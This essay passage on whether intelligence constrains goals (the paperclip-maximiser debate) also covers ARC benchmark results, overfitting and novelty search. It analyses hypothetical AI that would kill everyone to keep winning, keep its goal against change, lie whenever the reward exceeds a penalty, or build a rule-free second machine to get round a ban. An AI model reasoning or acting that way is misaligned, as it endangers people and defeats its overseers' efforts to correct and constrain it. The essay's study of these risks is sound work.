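Müller and Cannon reject all four because people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. But to rule out the paperclip maximiser, they would need to show that all intelligent beings would do this, and the human example shows only that some do. Humans may also be a special case. Bostrom noted in 2003 that people have many competing drives and may have no top goal at all, while engineers could build a machine with a single, explicit one.

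Müller and Cannon then try reading "intelligence" as instrumental intelligence, which puts the first premise in doubt. AlphaGo is already superhuman at the board game Go and threatens nobody. A chess program has no information about the world beyond its 64 squares, so Müller and Cannon ask how it could "step out" of them and become dangerous. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro imagined a chess computer that realises it would win more often with more computing power and a secure electricity supply, and might conclude that killing everyone is the safest way to win. Müller and Cannon reply that this computer has stepped outside the frame of chess to consider the wider situation, which they regard as a mark of general intelligence.

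Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while the general must keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. If a machine can widen its view as the general does, they see no reason it would stop short of asking whether its goal is worth pursuing. Supporters of the standard argument seem to expect an advanced Go program to think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but never "Some things are more important than me winning at Go", a distinction Müller and Cannon find arbitrary.

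### How a Go program could think beyond the board

Müller and Cannon are right about existing Go programs. AlphaGo models only a board and can choose only moves in the game, so more computing time would improve only its play at Go.

But AlphaGo considers only moves in the game because its model and its list of actions are narrow, not because it can't question its goal. If engineers gave a planner a model that included its power supply and its opponent, along with ways to affect them, it could find plans outside the game while still aiming only to win. AIXI, the extreme case, considers every computable account of its surroundings, yet, as Müller and Cannon themselves observe, systems of this kind cannot revise their rewards.

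The general is a poor example for the same reason. She gives up a battle to win the war, so she changes only her means. Müller and Cannon give a better example, an adult who lets a child win at chess, because the adult gives up winning altogether. Even then, the adult may have wanted an enjoyable afternoon from the start and seen winning as only one way to have it. Considering more ways to reach a goal is different from judging the goal, so the line between the two Go thoughts is less arbitrary than it looks. The first is a prediction about what would stop the program from winning, and the second is a judgement about winning itself.

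### Why a maximiser would usually keep its goal

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) argues that the case for existential risk needs only instrumental intelligence. Going through the four options, he rejects the idea that a superintelligence could not reflect on its goals, since by definition it can do any kind of thinking that people can. He also rejects the idea that it would revise its goals and then ignore the new ones, because an AI's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. He expects it to reflect on instrumental goals all the time, but how often it would reflect on its final goal is an open question and may depend on its design.

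The remaining option, which Häggström largely accepts, is that the maximiser would reflect on its goal but not revise it. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead needs some standard for comparing the two goals. Since it has not changed its goal yet, that standard is still the number of paperclips. If it predicts a million paperclips from keeping its goal and a thousand from switching, it will not switch. It may understand ecology well, but that knowledge only helps it predict how many paperclips each choice would produce.

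Bostrom had used the same reasoning in 2003 to reach a hopeful conclusion. He argued that a superintelligence that started out friendly could be relied on not to give up its friendliness deliberately, just as a true friend would not choose to become someone who wants to hurt you. By the same argument, a superintelligence would also keep a bad first goal, so the choice of first goal is extremely important.

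The maximiser would change its goal in exceptional cases. In Häggström's example, a more powerful AI kidnaps the paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it refuses, the kidnapper will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If it obeys, the kidnapper will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. Obeying leads to more paperclips, so the maximiser rewrites its goal. It can't just pretend, because the kidnapper can read its source code. Häggström adds that the example may fail for an agent that follows functional decision theory, a newer and disputed account of rational choice designed partly to resist this kind of blackmail.

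Bostrom lists other cases in which an agent might have reason to change its final goals. If other agents can inspect its goals, it might make keeping its promises a final goal so that they will trust it and trade with it. It might also delete part of its goal if that part would almost never matter and would take up too much storage. An agent could also start with a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion.

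In the kidnapping example, the maximiser gives up its goal of maximising paperclips because doing so will lead to more paperclips. Häggström concludes that even reasoning that ends in a new final goal can be instrumental, and says he would struggle to name any part of intelligence that does not serve some goal. He sees no separate faculty of general intelligence that the standard argument could have overlooked.

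Häggström also replies to the claim that a Go program could not have certain thoughts. A superintelligent one, he argues, could certainly consider whether keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Its conclusion would depend on what "better" means. If "better" means winning more games of Go, and the promise doesn't affect the games, then keeping the promise is not better. Häggström compares the claim that it is better to the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, which a more intelligent mind is less likely to accept. The program could also work out that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, and carry on because its goal doesn't include obeying them.

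Häggström suggests that people change their goals partly because they are confused about what they want, while the maximiser knows exactly what it wants. The closest human example he can think of is a drug addict who robs his mother to buy heroin. The comparison is odd because a true maximiser has only one goal, while many addicts have other goals, such as quitting, that the craving overrides.

Häggström's argument has a more serious weakness. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why such an intelligent machine could not see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that switched for that reason would never have been a paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later acknowledged that this reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a mind can have a stable final goal,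 which is part of what he is defending. The argument shows that an agent that judges everything by paperclips will rarely choose another goal, but not that a highly intelligent agent could judge everything that way. It also covers only changes that the agent chooses, so a fault or further training could still alter its goal.

### What moral realism would change

Häggström's answer assumes that "better" means better for the agent's own goal. Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong regardless of what anyone wants. If they are correct, the Go program could understand "better" correctly and discover that killing everyone is worse.

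That discovery alone would not stop it. Häggström points out that two more claims would have to be true: any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn the moral truth, and knowing it compels the agent to act on it. He calls the whole combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. If it holds, most of his reasoning fails and the paperclip maximiser will probably abandon its goal. If moral facts exist but knowing them does not compel anyone to act, the machine might learn a great deal about ethics and still make paperclips.

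Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis could be true even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them, because an agent might be a perfect planner but lack some other ability needed to understand those facts. This is consistent with his definition of intelligence, but Müller and Cannon could reply that an agent worse than people at ethics does not exceed them in every field, and so may not count as a superintelligence. It could still be dangerous, though, if it could outplan everyone.

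Müller and Cannon consider whether their opponents could avoid the problem by saying that all goals are equally good. In their view, someone who said this could call extinction a risk only according to his or her own ethics, and could not even discuss whether it was bad. Häggström calls this a straw man, since he is very sceptical about moral realism yet debates ethical positions almost every day.

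Even a machine that acted on moral truth might not spare humanity. According to a passage Häggström cites from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, if pleasure were the only thing that mattered, a perfectly moral machine would have reason to turn all matter, including people, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which the machine uses almost all of the accessible universe to produce pleasure and leaves humanity the Milky Way.

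There are also possibilities between total freedom of goals and a single moral truth. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, suggested to Häggström that if a machine reflects on its goals, they might drift until they settle at one of a limited number of stable points. Designers would then need to start the machine close enough to a good point for its goals to settle there.

Häggström concludes that the Tall Order might be true, which lowers the risk without removing it. He puts the chance of an AI-related existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at roughly 10%, for reasons he gives elsewhere. Müller and Cannon also think highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly, though they would not call it superintelligence.

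### Whether doubt is part of intelligence

Some people think a machine unable to doubt its goal would be less intelligent for that reason, whether or not moral facts exist. The forum post *On the Impossibility of Intelligent Paperclip Maximizers* imagines putting every algorithm that could run on finite hardware into a robot body in a simulation of the earth and selecting the one that makes the most paperclips. The winner would never ask "why am I doing this?", because changing its goal would reduce its output. The post argues that it would therefore lack doubt, self-reflection and ethical understanding, and would be a collection of narrow skills, like a set of chess engines, rather than a general intelligence.

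One commenter replied that this only changes the meaning of "general intelligence". Most people use the term for a system that can solve many kinds of problems in many environments, and such a system doesn't have to question its final goal. Bostrom similarly warns that whether a machine is rational or morally justified should not distract us from how powerful it might be. A machine capable of turning the earth into factories could do so whether or not we called it intelligent.

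The imaginary contest also undermines the post's conclusion. By definition, the winner makes paperclips at least as well as any other algorithm. If making paperclips in a complicated world requires imagination and the ability to notice gaps in one's knowledge, the winner will have both. It only has to lack doubts that would lead it to stop making paperclips.

The author's stronger claim is that a block on questioning goals would hurt performance. They argue that abilities are connected, so the block would leave a blind spot that damages other kinds of thinking. They predict that an army of robots with narrow skills would lose to one with true general intelligence. This factual claim could be true of some designs. If engineers made a machine ignore every thought that conflicted with its goal, it might miss useful information. But Häggström's maximiser has no such block. It can consider any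 argument about ethics and then calculate how acting on it would affect the number of paperclips.

Another commenter asked whether psychopaths just aren't smart enough to know that other people dislike pain. Presumably many of them know it and don't care. If so, they are evidence against the idea that understanding a moral consideration always makes someone care about it, though a psychopath still has many ordinary human desires, unlike a mind with one goal.

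### Values as a guide to what matters

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) goes further and denies that goals and intelligence can be separated in any real mind. Its argument starts from the number of possibilities a mind faces. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a chess game can go in roughly 4 × 10^88 ways, more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10^2000 possible versions. No computer could examine them all, so an intelligent system has to know what is relevant before it starts searching.

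Heylighen argues that values guide living things without their having to work out the consequences of each action. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry because the taste is unpleasant, and that unpleasantness is also a prediction that the food may be poisonous. Evolution accumulated huge numbers of these shortcuts alongside knowledge, which is why he thinks evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden". He believes language models acquire something similar from human writing, and so would never suggest feeding people into a paperclip factory. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would have no such guide, and could not even list everything that might interfere with production, from termites and rust to sunspots.

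A maximiser doesn't need the exhaustive search that the calculation rules out. Deep Blue had a single fixed goal, and it beat the world chess champion by estimating which positions were promising, without examining anything like 10^88 games. We could call these estimates values, but all of them served the goal of winning. A paperclip maximiser could likewise treat whatever affected paperclips as relevant. It could do enormous damage without removing every obstacle, just as mining companies operate without a complete list of what could go wrong.

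Heylighen's argument is more persuasive as a claim about what people are likely to build. If the practical way to give a machine broad ability is to have it learn from people, it may also pick up human values, and a pure paperclip maximiser will be hard to make by accident. That would not refute the orthogonality thesis, which is about what is logically possible. Heylighen also expects that forcing a language model to maximise one quantity would make it less creative, more likely to exploit loopholes, and therefore less useful.

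Petsas argues that the goal is also hard to specify, because programmers would have to decide what counts as a paperclip. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, the maximiser becomes much less threatening. The programmers could show the machine a sample and tell it to make more like it, but they would still have to say whether "like" includes the sample's history or the dust on its surface. Petsas concludes that even slightly abstract goals involve too many details to program in advance. A machine might instead learn from examples what a paperclip is, but it could learn the wrong thing, and one that filled the world with useless bits of wire would be no safer.

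### Bans and penalties

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that limiting what a maximiser may do, while leaving its goal alone, can't make it as safe as people hope, because an optimiser weighs every limit against other rewards. Suppose accuracy adds 100 points to a language model's reward. The model will give a false answer whenever doing so earns more than 100 extra points from user satisfaction. Sarma concludes that norms cannot govern optimisers, since a norm forbids an action rather than just reducing its reward.

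The example is correct for penalties. But an optimiser can also have a side constraint, like the route planner's ban on pedestrian streets. If S is an action's score and P is the penalty for breaking a rule, the two methods are:

- **Penalty:** choose the action with the highest S, after subtracting P from every action that breaks the rule.
- **Ban:** discard every action that breaks the rule, then choose the highest S among those left.

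Suppose a program chooses whichever option scores highest. It can give an honest answer worth 40 points, tell a flattering lie worth 190, or say nothing for 0. With a penalty of 100 for lying, the lie is still worth 90, so the program lies. With a penalty of 200, the lie falls to −10 and the program answers honestly, but it would still tell a lie worth 300. If lying is banned instead, the program never lies, however many points a lie would earn, and it says nothing if it has no honest answer to give. Ordinary chess programs likewise choose only from a list of legal moves, so they never weigh the advantage of moving a rook diagonally against a penalty for cheating.

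So not every optimiser gives up its limits for a higher score. A penalty can even have the same effect as a ban. If no two scores ever differ by more than 500 points before any penalty, and some permitted action is always available, a penalty of 501 points produces exactly the same choices as a ban.

Sarma anticipates part of this in a reply about lexicographic ordering, in which a system compares options on one value first and uses a second value only to break ties. Sarma says that such a system must at some point stop improving the first value and turn to the second, and that this point implies a rate at which it trades one value for the other. That is true if engineers decide that a certain level of the first value is good enough, but not if the ordering is strict. If a program always prefers fewer broken rules and uses the score only to break ties, no score can compensate for an extra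 broken rule.

Sarma also describes hard constraints as managing a system from outside. A filter can block the items on a list, but a system governed by norms would understand why they were wrong and recognise new cases. The argument applies only to systems in which maximising an objective determines every step, and Sarma leaves open what would happen in systems with other components. These restrictions make the claim much easier to defend, but it no longer covers every way to build an optimiser.

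A rule given to the paperclip maximiser can still fail in new cases. If its designers forbid it to kill anyone, it might take over all farmland or build a second machine that has no such rule. The ban removes only the plans it describes, and the maximiser then picks whichever remaining plan makes the most paperclips, which may be nearly as bad for people. Its designers would have to foresee every such plan or find a way to state the rule's purpose.

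Almost any action has some tiny chance of causing a death, so a ban on all such actions might leave the machine unable to act. The designers could instead forbid only actions with more than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a death. The machine would then accept any smaller risk for even one extra paperclip. It could also take many small risks that add up to a large one, unless the rule limited the total. A ban therefore prevents trade-offs only where its designers can say clearly which actions violate it.

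### Disagreements about words and about minds

If two people expect a machine to do the same things, but one calls it intelligent and the other calls it merely efficient, they disagree only about a word. Much of the argument about doubt is also about words, as is Sarma's decision to call optimisers instruments and not agents. However, the claim that enough reward will overcome a trained refusal is a prediction that researchers can test.

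Müller and Cannon disagree with Häggström about terminology, but also about whether a mind able to understand the whole world would change its own goal. They think it might come to see the goal as a mistake and change it. He thinks it would do so only if the change served its existing goal, unless understanding moral truths is enough to motivate any mind. Heylighen and Bostrom disagree partly about whether broad ability can develop in practice without many separate values to guide it. The paperclip story can't settle either dispute, because its premise is a machine with enormous skill and one permanent goal.

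## The ARC puzzles and intelligence as efficient learning

Some researchers think that whether a program is intelligent depends on how it got its skill. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. This is the main rival to Legg and Hutter's definition, which counts the reward an agent earns across many environments, regardless of how it earns it.

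### Skill and the ability to acquire it

When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, its builders had learned how to make a chess program but very little about human thought. Many researchers in the 1970s had believed that playing chess well required the full range of human reasoning.

Chollet argues that we mistake a machine's skill for intelligence because skill is good evidence of intelligence in people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, using a general ability that could have mastered many other things. A machine can reach the same level without that ability. He concludes that skill at a task does not demonstrate intelligence unless the task is itself to learn a broad range of new tasks.

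In his view, developers can "buy" skill by writing their own knowledge into the program, as Deep Blue's did, or by supplying more training data. Suppose a program stores every situation it has met in a video game, with a good action for each. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and copies the action. With unlimited examples, some stored situation will almost always be close enough, so the program will play superbly. But it will be no better at judging similarity than it was at the start, and it would need a new set of examples for a different game.

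In simplified form, Chollet's formula for the intelligence of a system is:

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

The value is how much we care about the task. The last three quantities use Kolmogorov complexity, the program length that also appears in the definition of AIXI:

- **Generalisation difficulty** is the share of the solution that is still missing, given what the system started with and the shortest program that does perfectly in training.
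- **Priors** are the share of the solution that the system contained before training.
- **Experience** is the new and relevant information that the system receives in training, measured against the length of the solution. Repeated or irrelevant data do not count.

For example, suppose two programs reach the same skill at a task that has a generalisation difficulty of 0.6 for both. Both have priors of 0.1, but the first needs experience of 0.2 and the second needs 0.5. The first scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) = 2 and the second scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5) = 1, so the first is twice as intelligent on this task. If a program contains the full solution from the start, the task has a generalisation difficulty of 0 for it, so it scores 0.

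Chollet also rejects the idea that the intelligent choice is the simplest rule that fits the data. Suppose a program learns that the point −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule is "true if above zero", which is wrong if −0.1 later turns out to be true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearest one gets −0.1 right. But the short rule would have been right if −0.1 had been false, so the example shows that a simple rule can fail without giving a general reason to prefer a longer one.

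The formula cannot be computed exactly, and the result depends on which tasks someone includes and values. Chollet accepts this, and says that other definitions may be valid for other purposes. The formula also does not measure a system's goals. A program with one permanent goal would score highly if it learned new skills quickly to serve that goal. So under this definition, a high score on an objective does not prove intelligence, but a maximiser could still be intelligent, and an intelligent system might not be safe.

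### Wang's definition

The computer scientist Pei Wang also ties intelligence to learning. He considers a system intelligent if it adapts to its environment even though it lacks the knowledge, time and memory to work out the best answer. A traveller in a strange city who has to choose a bus before it leaves needs intelligence in this sense, but a route planner with a complete map and time to compare every route does not.

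This reverses Legg and Hutter's ranking. AIXI has unlimited computing power, so it never faces the shortage that Wang considers essential. A system that does face the shortage can't reliably find the maximum of anything, though it may still pursue a fixed objective as well as it can.

Chen takes from Wang four criteria for judging definitions of intelligence, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap first proposed: similarity to ordinary usage, exactness, fruitfulness for science, and simplicity. On this approach, we should ask which definition is more satisfactory, and asking which is correct makes little sense. Wang's definition is close to how people use the word, but it gives no number. Chollet's is more exact and led to a test.

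### What an ARC puzzle looks like

The test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured input and output grids, usually about three, followed by an input grid whose output is missing. The solver has to work out the rule that turns inputs into outputs and draw the missing grid.

In one puzzle, the input contains a red shape and a blue shape, and in the output the red shape has moved towards the blue one until they touch. No instructions mention moving or touching. A rule like "move the red shape four cells to the right" might fit one example but would fail wherever the gap is different. The solver must choose the size of the output grid and the colour of every cell, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong.

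The puzzles involve no language and rely only on what Chollet believes people know from birth, such as that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, and how to count small numbers. He created 1,000 of them, mostly by hand, and kept 200 secret so that neither a program nor its developers could prepare for them. He found that most people could solve most of the puzzles without practice, and wrote in 2019 that no existing machine-learning method seemed able to tackle them.

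### Scores from 2020 to 2026

In the first public contest, in 2020, the winning program solved about 20% of the secret puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best contest score reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a model further while it takes the test. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a language model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 87.5% on a separate set of 100 puzzles. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (Pfister and Jud, 2025) gives an estimated computing cost of $346,000, or about $3,460 per puzzle.

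The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released a harder version called ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. People take about five minutes on one of its puzzles, compared with 30 seconds on an original one, according to the Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24% at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle. By December 2025 the startup Poetiq had reached 75% on the public puzzles using OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at under $8 per puzzle, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). Faisal reports in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) that Yi-Chia Chen won the contest in December 2026 with 91.25% on the secret puzzles, and that three other teams passed 85%.

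ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has a handful of possible actions, but isn't told the rules or the aim. The score depends on how few actions a system needs compared with people, so trying things at random lowers it, while thinking between moves does not.

Leading models scored below 1% at the launch. In July, GPT-5.6 scored 7.8%, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called scandalous. Faisal reports that by December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the Foundation's standard set-up with 81.2%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that set-up and 100% with software that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next.

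A model's score can therefore depend heavily on the software around it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in GPT-5.6. One setting kept the model's earlier reasoning and the other condensed long histories. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 completed all six levels with the new settings. Remembering past moves helps in almost any long task, so this gain is not specific to ARC. It suggests that the early scores partly reflected poor memory as well as poor learning.

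The later models also learned the games quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this earlier version of Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The model wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for planning its moves.

This is strong evidence of efficient learning within a game. But Chollet's formula divides by priors as well as experience, and the test counts only actions. A language model starts with an enormous amount of training, and nobody knows how much of it is relevant to these games. Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. By Chollet's formula, this model could be more intelligent than one with a much higher score and far more prior knowledge.

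### Whether mass trial and error counts

Pfister and Jud argue that o3's result does not demonstrate general intelligence. ARC puzzles are unusually easy to search because each rule combines a small set of basic operations, such as copying, rotating or recolouring, and the examples let a solver check a rule before submitting an answer. A program with enough computing power can therefore try huge numbers of combinations until one fits, which is how they think o3 worked.

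Most problems outside the test lack these features. Someone planning a career can't try thousands of careers first, and no list of basic operations covers the choices. Pfister and Jud distinguish finding a useful way to represent a problem from searching for the best answer within that representation. ARC supplies the representation, so it mainly tests the search.

The description of ARC is convincing, but o3's high cost does not by itself count against its intelligence as Chollet defines it. His formula measures how efficiently a system uses information. He mentions computational efficiency separately, as something others might want to include.

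ARC-AGI-3 also removes part of the advantage that Pfister and Jud describe. A player has to discover the aim, and every experiment counts against its score, so it can't freely test thousands of strategies in the game. Models' scores still rose from under 1% to over 80% in about nine months, and Pfister and Jud's objection explains these later results less easily than o3's. The objection still applies in part, because the games have simple controls, fixed rules and a definite way to win, and many real problems have none of these.

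### Overfitting a test of generalisation

Secret puzzles prevent a program from memorising the answers. Chollet also wanted puzzles that nobody could produce in bulk, because otherwise developers could get a good score by training a program on many similar puzzles. This second safeguard failed. The Foundation describes a simple method in which a model generates new puzzles, solves them, checks the solutions automatically and trains on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, a secret puzzle will probably resemble one the model has trained on. The team that won the 2025 contest trained on artificially generated puzzles.

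The Foundation believes that leading models have had this kind of practice, by accident or on purpose. It gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think a puzzle written as numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours. The model's reasoning labelled 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC assigns to those numbers. The model had almost certainly been trained on ARC data, but the test doesn't show how much that raised its score.

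A test of generalisation can be overfitted even if no test question leaks. Whether a question is new depends on what the system has practised, and test designers usually can't see that. The score is a proxy for the ability to learn, and developers who optimise the score can raise it faster than the ability. Scores fell to below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 soon after systems had done well on ARC-AGI-2, which fits this explanation. But the new test also required exploration and memory, so overfitting may not explain the whole drop.

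The Foundation tries to fix this by making its secret tests differ in kind from the public examples. For ARC-AGI-3, it also compared the games with one another. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate programs combined. For example, two games that each need 100 lines of code would fail if 100 lines could solve both. These measures make practice less useful for a while, but developers can start generating similar games as soon as they have seen a few. The Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4, a test of inventing new ideas, in early 2027.

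A test can also overstate a model's ability if it includes each question only once. Suppose a model has a 97% chance of answering a question correctly each time, and its mistakes are independent. It will get five tries in a row right only 86% of the time. Occasional slips are enough to produce this drop, so it would not show that the model had memorised anything. But the lower figure matters more to someone who wants to rely on the model.

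### A claimed proof that optimisers must forget

Chollet criticises the objectives that researchers choose. Ibias (2025) goes further in *Optimisation Is Not What You Need* and claims to have proved that optimisation methods cannot produce cognition. The argument concerns catastrophic forgetting, in which a system abruptly loses what it has learned when it trains on something new. McCloskey and Cohen described this problem in neural networks in 1989.

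Ibias considers any model that learns by adjusting weights to reduce an error. The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Train the model on one set of inputs, and then on a second set that shares no inputs with the first and poses a different problem.
2. The model learns something from the second set, so its weights change.
3. Weights that solve different problems give different outputs on every possible input.
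4. The model's answers to the first set have therefore changed, so it has forgotten them.

The third step is false. Changing the weights changes the output on some inputs, but it can leave others exactly as they were. A model with two weights is enough to show this:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

If both weights start at 0, training the model to output 2 for the input (1, 0) raises w₁ to 2 and leaves w₂ at 0. Training it next to output 5 for (0, 1) raises w₂ to 5. Gradient descent doesn't change w₁ in this second step, because x₁ is 0 and w₁ therefore has no effect on the output. The weights are now (2, 5), and the model still outputs 2 for (1, 0), so it has learned a second problem by optimisation without forgetting the first.

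Ibias uses the same step to prove that every optimisation method overfits, so that proof fails too. If the true rule is 2x₁ + 5x₂, the model has found it from two examples and will correctly give 7 for the new input (1, 1).

### What is true about forgetting

Although the theorem is wrong, the problem does arise when two tasks need the same weights. Suppose a model has learned that (1, 0) gives 2, and must now learn that (1, 1) gives 5. It currently answers 2 for (1, 1), so it needs to add 3. Both weights affect that answer equally, so gradient descent raises each by 1.5, from (2, 0) to (3.5, 1.5). The model now gets (1, 1) right, but gives 3.5 for (1, 0) instead of 2.

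This forgetting was avoidable, because the weights (2, 3) give the right answer to both examples. The model would have reached them if it had kept training on the first example alongside the second, a remedy researchers call rehearsal. Other remedies limit changes to the weights that matter most for old tasks, or give each task its own part of the network. Sometimes no weights fit both examples. If (1, 0) must give 2 and (2, 0) must give 5, this model can learn one only by losing the other, though a larger model might fit both.

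Real networks share weights among many tasks, so they often forget earlier tasks when they learn new ones. Ibias surveys the remedies and finds that they reduce forgetting but do not eliminate it. This summarises practical experience reasonably well, but it does not show that every optimiser must forget.

Ibias also tests an alternative called Unsupervised Cognition, which stores a representation of each input and builds more general ones from them. It classified 95.32% of breast-cancer cases correctly both before and after learning a diabetes task. But as Ibias notes, a plain table of answers would not forget either, since new entries leave old ones untouched. Remembering everything is therefore not enough for cognition. Results on two small medical datasets are also weak evidence of whether the method could match large networks on harder problems.

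The paper is wrong to conclude that a single huge neural network will be unable to solve multiple different tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, and completed the video game Pokémon FireRed. Developers largely avoid the problem the paper predicts by training on a mix of many kinds of material instead of teaching one task at a time.

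A system can also learn something new without changing its weights. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a language-model agent that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. Within a game, the agent tests guesses about the rules in short bursts of moves. It saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files it can consult later. The model's weights stay fixed during the game, so learning a new rule can't overwrite its older skills, though the agent might still overlook or misread its notes.

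Optimisation has contributed to most of the progress on ARC. For each contest, one of the entries Frieder selected used weights trained by reinforcement learning. *ARC Prize 2025* attributes much of that year's progress to programs that repeatedly revise their solution to a puzzle using feedback, which is optimisation on a small scale. These systems learn quickly during a test partly because developers optimised them beforehand.

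Chollet writes that researchers can treat creating an intelligent system as an optimisation problem, with a computable approximation of his formula as the objective. Such a system would still come from maximising a fixed quantity, but that quantity would be how efficiently it learns across many tasks. His disagreement with those who train programs to win at chess or video games is therefore about what to optimise.

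## The maze experiment and search without a goal

In *Abandoning Objectives*, the computer scientists Lehman and Stanley (2011) asked whether a search can reach its goal more often by ignoring it. They evolved programs to steer a simulated robot through a maze. On a hard maze, the search almost always failed when they selected the programs that finished closest to the exit, and almost always succeeded when they selected the ones that finished somewhere new. Their result mainly concerns whether pursuing a fixed objective is useful.

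### How the robots evolved

A small neural network controlled each robot. Its inputs came from six sensors that measured the distance to the walls and four that showed the rough direction of the exit, and its outputs turned and moved the robot. Lehman and Stanley improved these networks with an evolutionary algorithm, which tests a population of candidates, copies the highest-scoring ones with random changes, and repeats the process. The networks started simple and could gain connections. Each robot had a fixed time to move and solved the maze if it finished within five units of the exit.

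Lehman and Stanley compared three ways of scoring the robots. The first gave a robot a higher score the closer it finished to the exit. The second, which they call novelty search, used the average squared distance from the robot's final position to the nearest final positions of other robots, including an archive of unusual earlier ones. For example, if the three nearest were 1, 2 and 3 units away, the score would be (1 + 4 + 9) ÷ 3, or about 4.7. A robot earned nothing extra for finishing at the exit. The third method assigned scores at random.

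They ran each method 40 times on each maze. The table shows how many runs solved the maze and, where the paper gives it, the average number of robots tested before one succeeded.

| Selection by | Medium maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the exit | 40 of 40 (56,334 robots) | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 (18,274 robots) | 39 of 40 (35,109 robots) |
| Random scores | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

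A later passage in the paper gives 4 successes instead of 3 for selecting robots by closeness to the exit on the hard maze. Either way, this method worked no better there than selecting robots at random.

### Why getting closer led to dead ends

In the hard maze, several dead ends lead towards the exit, while the correct route first leads away from it. Suppose the robots start 50 units from the exit. Selection for closeness could then go wrong as follows:

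1. Most of the first robots barely move, so they finish about 50 units from the exit.
2. A few enter a dead end and finish 20 units away. They have the best scores, so the algorithm copies their networks.
3. One robot happens to take the first turn of the correct route and finishes 60 units away. It scores worse than a robot that never moved, so the algorithm discards its network.
4. Soon nearly every robot finishes in the dead end. Small changes to the networks either leave the robots there or lower their scores, so progress stops.

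Novelty search, by contrast, gives the robot in step 3 a high score because it finishes at least 10 units from all the others, so the algorithm copies its network. A robot that finishes in the crowded dead end scores almost nothing. Some descendants of the step 3 robot then go further along the correct route, because that is where the unvisited places are.

Researchers call an objective deceptive when following it step by step leads a search away from the objective's maximum. Lehman and Stanley compare this to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when people pull their fingers apart. To get out, they first have to push their fingers together, which looks like the wrong direction.

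In Bottou and Bousquet's terms, this failure was an optimisation error, because a better network existed and the search did not find it. It was not overfitting, in which a model does well in training and worse on new cases. These robots did badly in training, and there were no new cases, since Lehman and Stanley tested them in the maze where they had evolved. Early stopping would only have ended the failed search sooner. The objective was not wrong either, unlike the one in the boat race, because no robot could score higher than one that reached the exit.

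An unlimited search that compared every possible network would not get stuck, because it would find one that reached the exit and rank it first. The experiment is therefore evidence against rewarding every small step towards an objective, but not against having a fixed objective. Lehman and Stanley had one themselves, and their program checked every robot against it to determine when to stop. A robot stuck in a corner is harmless, but a maximiser with a better search method would not get stuck, so the experiment does not show that maximisers are safe.

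### Whether greatness can be planned

Lehman and Stanley designed the mazes to be deceptive, so success there might not carry over to ordinary problems. They therefore also evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot to walk as far as possible in 15 seconds. Over 50 runs, robots selected for distance travelled 2.88 metres on average and 6.8 metres at best, while robots produced by novelty search travelled 4.04 metres on average and 13.7 metres at best. Walking requires a rhythm, but a robot that is only beginning to develop one tends to fall over at once. Selection for distance discards that robot and keeps those that fall forwards a little further.

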